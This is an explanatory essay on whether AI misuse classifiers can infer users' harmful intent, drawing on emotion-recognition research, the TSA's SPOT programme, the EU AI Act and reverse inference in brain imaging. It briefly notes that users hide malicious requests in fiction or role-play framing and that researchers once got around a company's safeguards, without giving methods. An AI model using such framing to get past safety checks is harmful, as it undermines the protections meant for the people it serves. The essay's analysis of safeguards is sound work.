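# Can classifiers infer harmful intent from what users write to AI systems?

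## What does it mean for a classifier to infer harmful intent?

AI companies screen the conversations that people have with their chatbots. Misuse classifiers do much of this screening. They are automated systems that label a prompt, an answer or a whole conversation as harmful or allowed. One goal is to find users with harmful intent, meaning users whose purpose is to cause harm. A classifier has to infer that purpose from surface signals in the conversation, such as the words, the topic, the tone and the reasons a user gives, because it cannot observe the purpose itself.

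Someone who has forgotten their phone's passcode might ask a chatbot how to get into a locked phone without it. A stalker who has taken an ex-partner's phone might type the same question. Requests that serve both legitimate and harmful purposes are called dual-use requests, and they are common in cybersecurity. Companies hire penetration testers to break into their own systems, and the testers do much of what a criminal intruder does. In an account of the classifiers on its Claude Fable 5 model, Anthropic says the difference is "who is doing the work, and under what authorization", neither of which has to appear in the text of a request.

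### Four possible targets

At least four things about the phone request could earn it a high score, and they come apart.

The topic of a request is the easiest thing for a classifier to identify. The request is about getting past phone security whether the owner or the stalker sends it, so a topic classifier correctly gives both the same result. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it sent queries on some topics to a weaker model. In the help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the company lists virology, toxicology and drug design among the affected subjects, and advises against using Fable 5 for professional biology research. Redirecting a toxicologist's query because of its topic does not imply anything about the toxicologist's intent.

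A classifier can also score the danger of the answer. *WildSEEK* (2026), a benchmark for questions that seek information, uses a rubric that fails an answer if reading it would bring a hypothetical harmful actor measurably closer to their goal. Advice to visit the manufacturer with proof of purchase would pass and a working bypass would fail, whether the owner or a stalker asked. OpenAI's safe completions use a similar idea, training models to keep the answer within safety limits, which OpenAI contrasts with "a binary classification of the user's intent". Anthropic's list of prohibited cyber uses is also largely a judgement of danger. It includes methods for evading antivirus software, which Anthropic blocks even though defenders use them regularly, because they have potential for harm and appear frequently in real attacks.

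Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark, *OpenSafeIntent*, to isolate the user's purpose. They wrote benign, dual-use and malicious versions of 115 tasks, keeping the subject, the kind of help and the level of detail as constant as they could. They argue that with unmatched prompts, nobody can tell whether a model is responding to intent or to topic, wording and difficulty. The design separates purpose from topic, but it separates purpose from wording less well, because only the wording makes the malicious version malicious, and a real stalker could send the dual-use version instead.

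Purpose is still worth inferring because wording can mislead. *Paved with True Intents* (Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues, 2026) points out that people hide malicious requests inside fiction, role-play and educational framing, while innocent requests often contain alarming words. One prompt in its dataset casts the chatbot as a sharpshooter called Raven in a dystopian future, then asks for tips on aiming in a video game. Annotators wrote a one-sentence description of the intent behind each prompt. Their instructions were to identify the information or output the user wanted, and to assume nothing about true motivation beyond what the text supports. This sense of "intent" is narrower than purpose, because under those rules the owner and the stalker both intend to get into a phone.

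Finally, a classifier may try to predict how likely the user is to act, which depends on means, opportunity and nerve as well as purpose. This prediction matters most to a company deciding whether someone poses a threat to another person. It can be alarming even when the topic and the answer are both harmless. For example, a man with a settled plan to attack someone may ask only what time a certain shop closes.

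### Purpose, knowledge and recklessness

Anscombe's *Intention* (1957) introduces the subject under three headings: the expression of intention for the future, intentional action, and intention in acting. The stalker could fall under all three. He intends to read the messages tonight, he is intentionally typing a question, and he is typing it with the intention of finding out where his ex-partner lives. Harmful intent is chiefly the third, the intention with which someone asks, and it is the hardest for an onlooker to see.

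Intending harm takes more than wanting it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) describes Michael Bratman's view that even a person's strongest desire can fall short of intention, because it need not involve a commitment to act. An intention controls conduct, resists reconsideration and leads to further planning about means. The entry also distinguishes preparing to do something from beginning to do it. Buying flour and eggs is preparation for baking, which begins when the baker turns on the oven the following week. If a question to a chatbot belongs to a plan at all, it is usually preparation, and like buying flour, it could serve many different purposes.

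Criminal law makes finer distinctions within the same idea. The *Model Penal Code* is a template for American criminal statutes. According to Open Casebook's *MPC culpability definitions*, it was meant to replace terms such as "maliciously" and "wickedly", which have no fixed meaning, with four mental states in descending order of blame. A person acts purposely when causing the result is their "conscious object", and knowingly when they are aware that the result is practically certain. Acting recklessly means consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustifiable risk. Acting negligently means failing to notice such a risk when one should have. Under the Code, "with intent" means only "purposely".

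Suppose a customer tells a phone repairer that he will use the unlocked phone to track down and hurt his ex-partner, and the repairer, who only wants the fee, unlocks it. The repairer acts knowingly if he is practically certain of what will follow, and recklessly if he merely suspects it and goes ahead anyway. In both cases, his purpose is to get paid. A purpose generally still counts if it is conditional. Someone who means to hurt a partner only if the phone contains proof of an affair still has the purpose of hurting them. The exception is when the condition removes the harm that the law aims to prevent.

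Intent is less clearly defined in ordinary speech and other legal systems than in the Code. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a man who is paid to pump water into a house's cistern and keeps pumping after he realises the water is poisoned. On this account, he poisons the inhabitants intentionally, although he neither intended nor desired their harm. Lawyers speak of oblique intent when harm is a side effect of what a person directly intends, and Ashton (2021), in *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent*, notes that it can suffice for murder in the UK. If harmful intent means purpose, it excludes both the man at the pump and the repairer. It may still be right for a company to refuse to help them, but it would need grounds other than their purpose.

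### Fantasising, venting and asking

People also write about harm without intending to cause any. Gilberto Valle, a New York City police officer, belonged to an online fetish community and discussed kidnapping and sexual violence against particular women. A jury convicted him of conspiracy to kidnap in 2013, but the trial judge, Gardephe, acquitted him of that charge in *United States v. Valle*. Valle and his correspondents had supposedly agreed on dates for kidnappings, but the dates passed and nobody in the chats asked why nothing had happened. Gardephe saw only one plausible explanation, that everyone involved understood no kidnapping would take place. Valle had also repeatedly lied to his supposed accomplices about himself.

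The government appealed and lost. Justia's *United States v. Valle* (2015) quotes the appeal court as finding the link between fantasy and intent "too tenuous" for fantasy alone to count as proof. According to LexPlug's case brief, *United States v. Valle*, nothing distinguished the allegedly real plans from chats acknowledged to be role-play. Parker, who wrote the appeal court's opinion, insisted that a line between fantasy and criminal intent still exists and that courts must be able to find it.

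A company can suspend an account without the proof beyond reasonable doubt that a criminal conviction requires, so the Valle case sets no standard for classifiers. It is still a reason for caution, because the messages were plentiful, explicit and violent, yet the clearest evidence against a real plan was that nobody commented after each planned date had passed.

Venting can also look like a statement of intent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that "I am going to" is the ordinary way to express an intention, and that it also looks like a statement of belief about the future. But someone who shouts "I'm going to kill him" after a bad day at work may neither intend to do it nor believe they will. Questions are even weaker evidence of intent, because asking how to do something doesn't commit the asker to doing it. A novelist, a worried parent and a thief can all want to know how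 thieves unlock phones.

### From score to action

A misuse classifier takes in text and returns a score, often a number between 0 and 1 that serves as an estimated probability of harm. Ferrao and colleagues, for example, averaged the harm probabilities from three small language models and selected prompts scoring between 0.35 and 0.65 as the difficult ones for human annotators to label. What the score measures depends on the labels used to train the classifier. If those labels identify topics, the classifier will estimate the probability that a text is about a topic, whatever its developers call the score.

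The developer then chooses a threshold, and a score above it triggers an action. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic describes a deliberate "safety margin": its cyber classifiers let a request through only if it looks very clearly safe, so they block some requests that are probably benign. The company made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch, accepting that it would block more innocent requests in order to miss fewer harmful ones. Anthropic reports that the safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions on average at launch. Retraining a classifier, like moving its threshold, can also increase false positives. After Amazon researchers found a way around the safeguards, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks their technique in over 99% of cases but also flags harmless coding and debugging more often.

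The actions companies take range from mild to severe. Fable 5 can pass a blocked request to a less capable Claude model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) explains that users of those models can retry on lower-capability ones. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a stricter refusal boundary, covering a broader range of cyber requests, for accounts that OpenAI assesses as higher risk. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* says that trained staff assess flagged accounts and conversations in context, and that OpenAI may then disable an account and ban the same user's other accounts. These actions need different justifications. Sending a question to a weaker model requires only an assessment of the request, but a ban is a decision about a person. If the stated reason for the ban is that the person means harm, a dangerous topic does not establish that.

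A classifier can sit at several points in the system, and each gives it different evidence:

- **On prompts**, it reads what goes into the model. This may include text the user never wrote: the checks on Fable 5 also cover memory, files and web search results, so Anthropic warns that content the user did not type can trigger a block.
- **On answers**, it reads what the model produces, and can stop a reply partway through.
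- **On activations**, the numerical states inside the model as it works, it can catch signs of a dangerous reply during generation. OpenAI added classifiers of this kind for sensitive domains in GPT-5.6. They are evidence of what the model is processing, which is one step further from the user's mind than the user's own words.
- **On account histories**, it can pick up patterns that no single conversation shows.

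The case for inferring intent is strongest where there is more context. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests on conversations about self-harm and violence in which typically no single message reveals harmful intent, but the whole conversation can. OpenAI also ran the tests with a safeguard that combines safety signals across conversations, and found significant gains over earlier models on every set. It designed the tests to mimic real situations, so the gains show that the model handles signs the designers recognised as worrying, but not how often real users who show those signs mean harm.

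### Counting the errors

Four numbers describe how well a classifier performs. In a hypothetical batch of 1,000 conversations, the user has a harmful purpose in 100.

| | Harmful purpose | No harmful purpose | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Flagged | 80 | 45 | 125 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 855 | 875 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of all conversations that are harmful, here 100 of 1,000, or 10%. Sensitivity is the share of harmful conversations that the classifier flags, 80 of 100, or 80%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless conversations that it flags, 45 of 900, or 5%. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged conversations that are harmful, 80 of 125, or 64%. A reviewer opening a flagged conversation needs the positive predictive value, which falls as the base rate falls, even if sensitivity and the false-positive rate stay the same.

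All four depend on what the columns count. OpenAI estimated before launch that about 8.6 in every 100,000 conversation turns with GPT-5.6 Sol would contain output violating its harassment policy. That is a rate of policy-violating outputs, and the share of users who set out to harass someone could be higher or lower. Measuring that share would require a way to know users' purposes without relying on the classifier's verdict.

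Two older fields have struggled with similar inferences. Software that reads emotion from faces might conclude from a scowl that a person is angry, but psychologists dispute whether faces support such conclusions. In brain imaging, researchers use reverse inference to reason from activity in a region to the mental state that may have produced it. By Bayes' rule, the strength of that inference depends partly on how often the same activity occurs without that state. Unlike with scowls and brain scans, people can use words to state a purpose outright or to lie about one. But the sentence about the locked phone doesn't state a purpose, and someone who forgot their passcode is as plausible a writer of it as a stalker.

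## Why is reading emotion from faces disputed?

In the 1960s the American psychologist Paul Ekman tested whether people everywhere read emotions from faces in the same way. He showed photographs of faces to people in Papua New Guinea who had met few outsiders and seen no films or television, and they picked the same emotions as people elsewhere. His conclusions became known as basic emotion theory. It holds that a few emotions, usually anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise, evolved with their own facial expressions, which people everywhere make and recognise.

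A simpler version of Ekman's theory, in which a smile reliably shows happiness and a scowl reliably shows anger, has spread far beyond psychology. Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019), in *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, call it the common view and report finding it in children's books, psychiatric tests, courtrooms and software. Microsoft, for instance, offered a tool that it said could detect what a person was feeling from video of their face. Ekman's own theory leaves more room for variation. He introduced the idea of display rules, the social norms that lead people to hide or adjust what they show. Barrett and colleagues say they are judging only whether the evidence is good enough for the uses people make of it, not Ekman's theory itself.

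Even the classic evidence is more mixed than is often reported. Ekman also read short stories to people in Papua New Guinea and asked them to show how their faces would look if the events had happened to them. A review, *Cultural differences in the production of emotional facial expressions* (2026), states that Americans recognised these poses with high accuracy. But according to Barrett and colleagues, 34 American students watched videotapes of nine people and chose from six emotions. They picked the intended emotion 73% of the time for happiness and 68% for sadness, but only 51% for anger, 46% for disgust, 27% for surprise and 18% for fear. Random guessing would be right about 17% of the time.

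### Four criteria

Barrett and colleagues argue that inferring anger from a scowl has to meet four criteria, the first two of which correspond to standard measures for classifiers. Reliability is how often people scowl when they are angry, which is equivalent to sensitivity. Specificity is how rarely they scowl when they are not angry, so high specificity means a low false-positive rate. Generalisability means that both results hold in other studies, situations and populations. Validity means that independent evidence, preferably not based on anyone's subjective report, shows that the scowling person is angry.

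A sign can do well on one criterion and still be useless because it fails another. If every angry person scowled, reliability would be perfect. But if everyone doing a hard sum scowled too, an observer couldn't tell from a scowl whether someone was angry or doing a sum.

The review counts rates of 70% to 90% as strong evidence for the common view, 40% to 69% as moderate and 20% to 39% as weak. Its main evidence on reliability comes from a meta-analysis, a statistical pooling of earlier results, by Duran and Fernández-Dols of 76 studies covering 4,487 people. On average, people made the expected face in 22% of emotional episodes, with rates for individual emotions ranging from 11% to 35%. In studies that measured intensity, the correlation between the expected face and the emotion averaged 0.31, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. So people scowl when angry more often than chance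 would predict, but software that relied on the expected face would miss most episodes.

Specificity is largely unknown, because most studies don't report how often people made the face without feeling the emotion. People who aren't happy can deliberately produce a Duchenne smile, which raises the cheeks and wrinkles the corners of the eyes, although many researchers have treated it as a sign of real happiness. In two studies of judo fighters who had just won a match, only 8 of 55 winners smiled this way in one and 25 of 119 in the other. Whether a winner was interacting with an audience predicted the smile better than how happy the winner reported being.

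Researchers almost never test validity, and a clean test seems difficult because nobody has an objective measure of anger. Skin conductance, for example, can rise, fall or stay the same when people are angry. Most studies therefore rely on what participants report feeling, or assume that a situation provokes a certain emotion. In 1983, experimenters gave babies a biscuit, took it away and interpreted the resulting scowls as anger. Members of the same team later concluded that such expressions go with distress in general.

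If self-reports are poor evidence of what people feel, the emotion may have been mismeasured in some of the episodes where the expected face did not appear, and the link between faces and feelings could be stronger than 22% suggests. Other researchers have contested the meta-analysis itself. Dawel, Krumhuber and Palermo (2025) cite work from both sides of that argument in *Faking It Isn't Making It* and still describe the link as weak and variable.

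People agree much more about what an emotional face should look like than they do in the faces they make spontaneously. In two studies, one in Canada and Gabon and the other in China, India, Japan, Korea and the United States, researchers asked students to pose the faces they believed they made. Barrett and colleagues rate the match with the expected faces as moderate to strong for anger, fear and surprise, while spontaneous faces matched less often. If the common view has shaped what people believe about their own faces, asking them to pose measures that belief well but is a poor test of whether it is true.

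### What actors do with their faces

Part of the problem may be how researchers ask people to portray emotions. A typical experiment gives untrained people a single sentence, such as "you have been insulted, and you are very angry about it", which encourages a stereotypical expression. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* (Le Mau, Hoemann and colleagues, 2021) examines 604 photographs of 155 professional actors from two books by the photographer Howard Schatz. Schatz had given the actors more detailed scenes to play, for example a biker who leaves a bar just as a man in a Porsche reverses into his Harley.

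A group of 839 online participants read the scenes without the photographs and rated how strongly each scene evoked 13 emotions: amusement, anger, awe, contempt, disgust, embarrassment, fear, happiness, interest, pride, sadness, shame and surprise. The researchers assigned each scene to the emotion with the highest rating. Separately, three trained coders recorded which facial muscles each actor had moved.

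The researchers then compared each face with the expression that basic emotion theory predicts. Their match score is twice the number of movements that the two faces share, divided by the total number of movements in both. If the actor's face and the predicted face each have four movements and share two, the score is 4 divided by 8, or 0.5. Most emotions had median scores below 0.4, which the researchers counted as weak. Only fear (0.44), happiness (0.50) and surprise (0.44) showed both moderate reliability and moderate specificity. Awe scored 0.63 but did not reach moderate specificity, and only two of the 604 scenes were about awe.

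Actors scowled in about 30% of the angry scenes, and about half of all scowls appeared in scenes about something else. Le Mau and colleagues call the second figure a false-positive rate, but in classifier terms it means that a scowl had a positive predictive value of about 50% for anger. When the researchers kept only the 444 most intense scenes, the average share of an emotion's expected expressions that appeared in scenes about other emotions rose from 58% to 77%, possibly because intense scenes evoked several emotions at once.

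Other groups rated the photographs of faces alone or together with the scenes. Ratings of the scene alone predicted the combined ratings better (median correlation 0.84) than ratings of the face alone did (0.66). Anger was the only emotion for which the face contributed more than the scene.

The study doesn't show what people's faces do when they are actually angry. The actors were performing, the still photographs left out movements that might have conveyed emotion, and everything came from North America. The study also relied on raters to decide which scenes counted as angry. It does show that actors, whose living depends on conveying emotion, mostly don't use the standard facial expressions to do it.

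### What a system learns from observers' labels

Software that recognises emotions must detect a facial movement and then infer what it means. Even detection is hard outside a laboratory. In a 2017 competition, 38 algorithms trained on a million images were tested on detecting facial movements in everyday pictures. Barrett and colleagues report that accuracy fell below 83%, compared with more than 90% in ideal conditions. Expert coders supplied the answers in both cases, so both figures measure agreement with people. But coders can check whether an eyebrow moved by looking at it, which they can't do for what the movement means.

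Nobody can verify from a photograph whether its subject is angry. Suppose a company pays people to label a million faces, and they label nearly every scowl "angry". A network trained on those labels will learn to label scowls as angry, and it may score 95% when tested on more labels from the same people. That score would be the same even if half of the scowling people were only concentrating. More photographs or a larger network would help the system predict the labels, but not what the people in the pictures felt. The same concern applies when annotators label prompts as malicious.

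People who label the emotion in a face can agree with each other and still be wrong. *Context Reconsidered* (Barrett, 2022) includes a close-up of the tennis player Serena Williams just after she beat her sister Venus at the 2008 US Open. Her eyes are pinched shut and her mouth is wide open, and in the close-up she appears to be screaming in terror. A system trained on what people see in the close-up would learn to label it "terror", and its developers would mark that answer correct.

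The usual method of collecting labels also makes observers agree more. In most experiments they choose from a short list of emotions, so they can't give an answer that isn't listed, such as "confusion". Barrett reports that 95% of the studies in one major meta-analysis worked this way. Participants in Western countries chose the expected answer about 85% of the time, and those in cultures less similar to the United States about 72%. When researchers let people use their own words, the answers vary far more. People on the Trobriand Islands of Papua New Guinea reliably see a threat in the wide-eyed, gasping face that supposedly shows fear.

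Dawel and colleagues trace much of the confusion to researchers conflating three questions: whether people's faces reflect what they feel, whether observers correctly identify what someone feels, and what observers think they see, whatever the person feels. Researchers can answer only the third question with posed photographs, because the people in them were not feeling the emotion, yet they have often reported the results as accuracy. Two-thirds of the face-perception studies from 2000 to 2020 that Dawel and colleagues surveyed took their pictures from just four sources.

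Observers' impressions of faces are still worth studying. Dawel and colleagues point to research showing that people are poor at telling from a face who will behave honestly, but that their impressions of trustworthiness influence votes and criminal sentences. A system that learned those impressions could predict how a jury would react to a defendant, but it would be a very poor way to decide whether the defendant was honest. Someone worried about violence needs to know what a person will do next, and *A Case for Moving Beyond Verbal Labeling in Facial Expression Perception Research* (2026) adds that there is little evidence that the faces people label as angry predict this.

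### The case for reading faces

Ekman and his supporters have answered these criticisms for years. Before the 2019 review, Keltner, a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, co-wrote a reply to a newspaper article by Barrett. According to the reply, nearly 200 replications support the finding that people in very different cultures match faces to the same emotion words. The reply also cites a study in which people in India and the United States described faces in their own words and still agreed, and more than 100 studies of spontaneous expressions. Keltner says Barrett's counterexamples involve faces that supporters of the theory never claimed were universal.

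The replications are weaker evidence than their number suggests, because agreement between observers does not in itself show what anyone feels. Studies of spontaneous faces are the right kind of evidence, but the later meta-analysis pooled such studies and arrived at 22%. Keltner also claims in his reply that distinct bodily changes accompany the classic expressions, but Barrett and colleagues cite a larger, later analysis that found no reliable bodily pattern for any emotion.

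Keltner's more recent work moves away from the six standard faces. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, the Association for Psychological Science's summary of the 2019 review, also describes an accompanying article by Cowen, Sauter, Tracy and Keltner. They argue that people express more than 20 emotions with voice and body as well as face, and in ways that vary with culture and situation. Both camps therefore agree that six faces without context are not enough. But Cowen and his co-authors expect large datasets to produce a map of distinct emotions and their expressions, while Barrett thinks that a facial movement has no emotional meaning apart from the other signals around it.

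The largest study on this side is *Sixteen facial expressions occur in similar contexts worldwide* (Cowen, Keltner and colleagues, 2021). They used a neural network to analyse about 6 million YouTube clips from 144 countries (Technology Networks, *The 16 Facial Expressions Most Commonly Shared Around the World*). Each of the 16 expressions tended to occur in particular contexts, such as weddings or sporting competitions, and these associations were 70% preserved across 12 world regions. In a University of California article, Anwar writes that people share about 70% of their expressions, which is a different claim, and quotes Keltner as saying that the result supports Darwin's theory of universal expressions.

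This is good evidence that facial expressions are not random and follow similar patterns in many places. But people in the same context can have different feelings. Wedding guests smile when they are happy, and also when they are bored and someone points a camera at them, so a study that links smiles to weddings can't show whether a smiling guest is happy.

*Beyond Valence and Arousal* (Simhon, Meiran and colleagues, 2025) came closer to measuring what people felt. The researchers showed 110 Israeli students short videos meant to provoke disgust, fear, amusement, sexual desire or no emotion, and filmed their faces with ordinary, near-infrared and thermal cameras, which picked up changes in blood flow and temperature as well as visible movement. They tested a classifier on each student in turn after training it on all the others. It identified the category of video about 44% of the time, against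 20% for guessing. The labels came from the videos, and 71% of the students' own reports agreed with them, so the classifier wasn't just reproducing onlookers' judgments. Its accuracy was also not explained just by telling pleasant from unpleasant or calm from excited.

The study shows that faces carry some information about specific emotions, but it gives much weaker support for reading emotions in the street or through a webcam. The students used a chin rest and watched clips chosen to provoke one emotion each. Even in these conditions, the classifier was wrong more often than right.

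A weak sign of emotion can still be useful. In the study of actors, 128 of the 604 scenes (21%) were about anger, so a photograph picked at random would have a 21% chance of showing anger. Seeing a scowl would raise that chance to roughly 50%, and Bayes' rule determines how large the increase would be in other settings. The increase could justify a second look or a question, but not acting as though the person were angry. Several weak signs together may do better. Barrett and colleagues suggest combining faces with posture, voice, bodily measurements and context, preferably for one individual over time, and they think only such a rich set of measurements is likely to identify emotions well.

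### Looking for hostile intent at airports

The United States ran a large and expensive programme to infer people's intentions from their behaviour. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which screens air passengers, began expanding Screening of Passengers by Observation Techniques (SPOT) in 2007. The programme drew in part on Ekman's research. Officers watched people in security queues for signs of stress, fear or deception on a checklist, and added up points for the signs they saw. A high enough score led to extra screening and sometimes to a referral to the police. The aim was to find people who meant to attack an aircraft, so officers were using fear and stress as indirect evidence of intent.

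The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported in 2010 that the TSA had deployed SPOT nationwide before establishing whether it had a valid scientific basis. When the GAO reviewed the programme again in 2013, the TSA had spent about $900 million on it. The GAO examined reviews covering more than 400 studies of deception and found that people who rely on behavioural signs detect lies about as well as chance, or slightly better. It also found that officers applied the checklist very differently. Over two years, some made no referrals while others made as many as 26 per 160 hours worked. The GAO recommended limiting the programme's funding.

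A 2011 study by the TSA's parent department found that SPOT identified high-risk travellers more often than random selection did. The GAO objected that officers knew which passengers they had selected at random, which could have affected how they treated them. The study also had to define "high-risk" by things it could count, such as arrests, false documents and prohibited items, so a nervous man with a forged passport counted as a success even though he might have had no wish to hurt anyone. At the 49 airports the GAO examined for 2011 and 2012, about 61,000 referrals for extra screening led to 365 arrests.

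The TSA later cut its checklist to 36 signs and gave the GAO 178 sources to support them. In 2017 the GAO reported that 175 of the sources offered no valid evidence for the signs they were meant to support, and that 28 of the 36 signs had no valid evidence. After a decade of use, the TSA still could not show that most of its signs were related to hostile intent. This doesn't prove that the signs were worthless, and a visible officer may deter some attackers.

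### The European Union's limits

The scientific dispute influenced European law. The EU's AI Act defines an emotion recognition system as one that identifies or infers people's "emotions or intentions" from biometric data (data about their physical or behavioural characteristics). Since February 2025, the Act has banned AI systems that infer emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. It classes other emotion recognition systems as high-risk, which brings further obligations.

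The Act's preamble gives the scientific reasons for the ban. It says that people express emotions differently across cultures and situations, and that even one person's expressions vary over time. It lists limited reliability, lack of specificity and limited generalisability as key shortcomings, the same three that Barrett and colleagues name at the start of their review. The preamble also refers to the imbalance of power at work and in education, which helps explain why the ban covers only those settings. Software that did what SPOT's officers did, using passengers' faces and movements, would fit the definition of emotion recognition, but the ban would not cover it because passengers are neither at work nor at school.

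The Act also does not classify software that merely detects a movement, such as a smile, as an emotion recognition system unless someone uses that movement to infer how the person feels.

These rules mostly do not cover text, because a person's writing is not in itself biometric data. Under the European Commission's guidelines of February 2025, the ban does not apply to inferring emotions from the content of written text, but it does apply to inferring them from how someone types, such as the rhythm of their keystrokes, because that is a behavioural characteristic. The ban therefore stops an employer from scanning its staff's faces for anger but not their emails, although data-protection law would still apply. A misuse classifier that uses only the words of a prompt is also outside the ban, even when its purpose is to infer an intention.

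## When can one reason back from a sign to a mental state?

With brain scans, as with facial expressions, one has to ask how often the sign appears without the mental state, even though a scan seems like more direct evidence. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) coarsely measures activity across the brain while a person does a task in a scanner. In forward inference, researchers start with a mental process and look for its effects, for example by asking people to read and recording which regions become active. In reverse inference, they start with an active region and infer that the person is engaged in a process that activated the same region in other studies.

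In *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?* (2006), the neuroscientist Russell Poldrack described an "epidemic" of reverse inference and admitted that his own papers contained it. One group scanned people as they punished uncooperative players in an economic game. They saw activity in the striatum, which other studies had linked to reward, and concluded that punishing people is rewarding. Another group found more striatal activity in rats suckling their pups than in rats on cocaine, and wrote that "pup suckling is more rewarding than cocaine".

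Forward inference can be useful without reasoning back from brain activity to a mental state. Psychologists disagree about whether people recognise words from a list through one process, a feeling of familiarity that varies in strength, or through familiarity plus a separate act of recollection. *Forward inference using functional neuroimaging* (Henson, 2006) describes an experiment in which people were scanned as they said whether they remembered seeing a word or merely knew that they had. One region was more active for "remember" and another for "know", which fits two processes better than one. The argument works even if both regions do many other things. But it would have been wrong to treat activity in the second region as a sign of "knowing", because in a follow-up experiment that region was most active when people were unsure of their answers, whether or not they had seen the word before.

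### From invalid argument to evidence

Reverse inference has the form "if this process occurs, this region is active; the region is active; so the process is occurring". This is invalid because something else could have activated the region, an error logicians call affirming the consequent. The argument would be valid only if the region were never active without the process.

Clouds are still evidence of rain, and Bayes' rule gives the strength of that evidence. In Poldrack's example, 30 of every 100 days are cloudy, 20 are rainy, and it never rains without clouds. So 20 of the 30 cloudy days are rainy, and seeing clouds raises the chance of rain from 20% to 67%.

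The rule is easiest to use with odds:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds before seeing the sign, here 20 rainy days to 80 dry ones, or 1 to 4. The likelihood ratio is how many times as often the sign occurs when the state is present as when it is absent. Clouds appear on 100% of rainy days and on 10 of the 80 dry days, or 12.5%, so the likelihood ratio is 8. Multiplying the prior odds by the likelihood ratio gives posterior odds of 8 to 4, or 2 to 1, which is the same 67%.

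The likelihood ratio of a classifier's flag is the classifier's sensitivity divided by its false-positive rate. For the hypothetical classifier described earlier, the ratio is 16, which turns prior odds of 1 to 9 into posterior odds of 16 to 9, or a probability of 64%, which is its positive predictive value. In the study of actors, scowls had a likelihood ratio of a little under 4 for anger.

How much we can infer from a sign depends mostly on its selectivity, meaning how rarely it occurs without the state. In a gloomier climate, it might still rain on 20 days out of 100, but 60 of the 80 dry days might be cloudy. It would still never rain without clouds, but seeing clouds would raise the chance of rain only from 20% to 25%.

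### Language and Broca's area

Poldrack applied the rule to the well-known link between language and Broca's area, in the left frontal lobe. He used BrainMap, a database that then held 3,222 comparisons from 749 papers. Each comparison contrasts brain activity in different conditions, such as reading words and looking at checkerboards. He drew a cube 20 mm wide around a point in Broca's area and counted how many comparisons reported activity inside it.

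| | Language | Not language | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Active | 166 | 199 | 365 |
| Not active | 703 | 2,154 | 2,857 |
| Total | 869 | 2,353 | 3,222 |

The area was active in 166 of the 869 language comparisons (19.1%) and in 199 of the 2,353 other comparisons (8.5%). Dividing the first rate by the second gives a likelihood ratio of about 2.3, which Poldrack reports as a Bayes factor. If a comparison was equally likely beforehand to involve language or not, activity in the area raises the probability that it does from 50% to 69%. Poldrack cites a convention that treats a Bayes factor of 1 to 3 as weak evidence, 3 to 10 as moderate, and above 10 as strong.

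The 69% figure assumes even starting odds. In the database, only 27% of all comparisons were about language, rising to 45% among the 365 with activity in the cube. So that activity makes language more likely, but a comparison picked at random from those 365 would still more likely than not be about something else.

A more precise sign is more selective. The Bayes factor rose to 4.5 when Poldrack shrank the cube to 4 mm and fell to 1.7 when he enlarged it to 40 mm. The region that researchers often call Broca's area has roughly the volume of a 28 mm cube, so their usual inferences from it are probably weaker than the one in his main example.

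The counts are only a rough guide, because "language" covers many different processes and the database reflects what scientists chose to study and publish, which isn't a random sample of brain activity.

### The iPhone and the insula

Martin Lindstrom brought reverse inference to a much larger audience with his *New York Times* article *You Love Your iPhone. Literally* (2011), in which he claimed that people love their phones and are not addicted to them. Lindstrom, a branding consultant, had commissioned brain scans of 16 people aged 18 to 25 as they heard or watched an iPhone ring and vibrate. The scans showed activity in the insula, which he linked to love and compassion.

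Poldrack and 44 other neuroscientists wrote to the newspaper to object. Poldrack published the uncut letter as *NYT Letter to the Editor* (2011), and its signatories include Barrett, who led the 2019 review of facial expressions. They point out that the insula is active in as many as a third of all brain imaging studies, and that in studies of decision-making its activity is linked more often to negative emotions than to positive ones. Four years earlier, the same newspaper had run another article that relied on the insula. Poldrack's *Inferring mental states from neuroimaging data* quotes that article's claim that insula activity showed voters' disgust at the politician John Edwards.

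Even on generous assumptions, the scans were only weak evidence that the volunteers loved their phones. If love always activated the insula, and the region were also active a third of the time without love, the likelihood ratio would be 3. Someone who had thought there was a 10% chance of this love before seeing the scans should have raised it to 25%.

Another objection in the letter is that brain regions rarely map one-to-one to mental states. Bayes' rule doesn't require such a mapping, because a sign can be strong evidence for a state without being exclusive to it. But a region that is active in a third of all studies is not nearly selective enough to be strong evidence.

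Lindstrom replied that the company he hired had used standardised methods and produced reproducible results. The neuroscientist Tal Yarkoni, who had signed the letter, answered on his blog that nobody has a standardised method for reading love or addiction from brain images.

### Using the whole brain

Researchers can improve reverse inference by counting findings across the literature instead of relying on impressions of it, and by using patterns across the whole brain instead of single regions. Yarkoni, Poldrack and others built Neurosynth, which automatically extracts the locations of brain activity from published papers, along with the terms that each paper uses often. An early version covered 5,809 papers. For each point in the brain, Neurosynth estimates how often papers report activity there when they use a term such as "pain", and how often when they don't. These are the two rates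 used to calculate a likelihood ratio. A classifier can then choose which of two or more terms best fits a new activity map.

Decoding of this kind can work well in the laboratory. Weiskopf's *Data Mining the Brain to Decode the Mind* describes an experiment by Kamitani and Tong in which people looked at striped patterns with one of two tilts while a scanner recorded activity in their visual areas. The researchers trained a classifier to tell the tilts apart. They then overlaid the two patterns, asked people to attend to one, and used the classifier to work out which. This did not require any brain region to be dedicated to one tilt. The researchers could check the classifier's answers because they had told each person which pattern to attend to.

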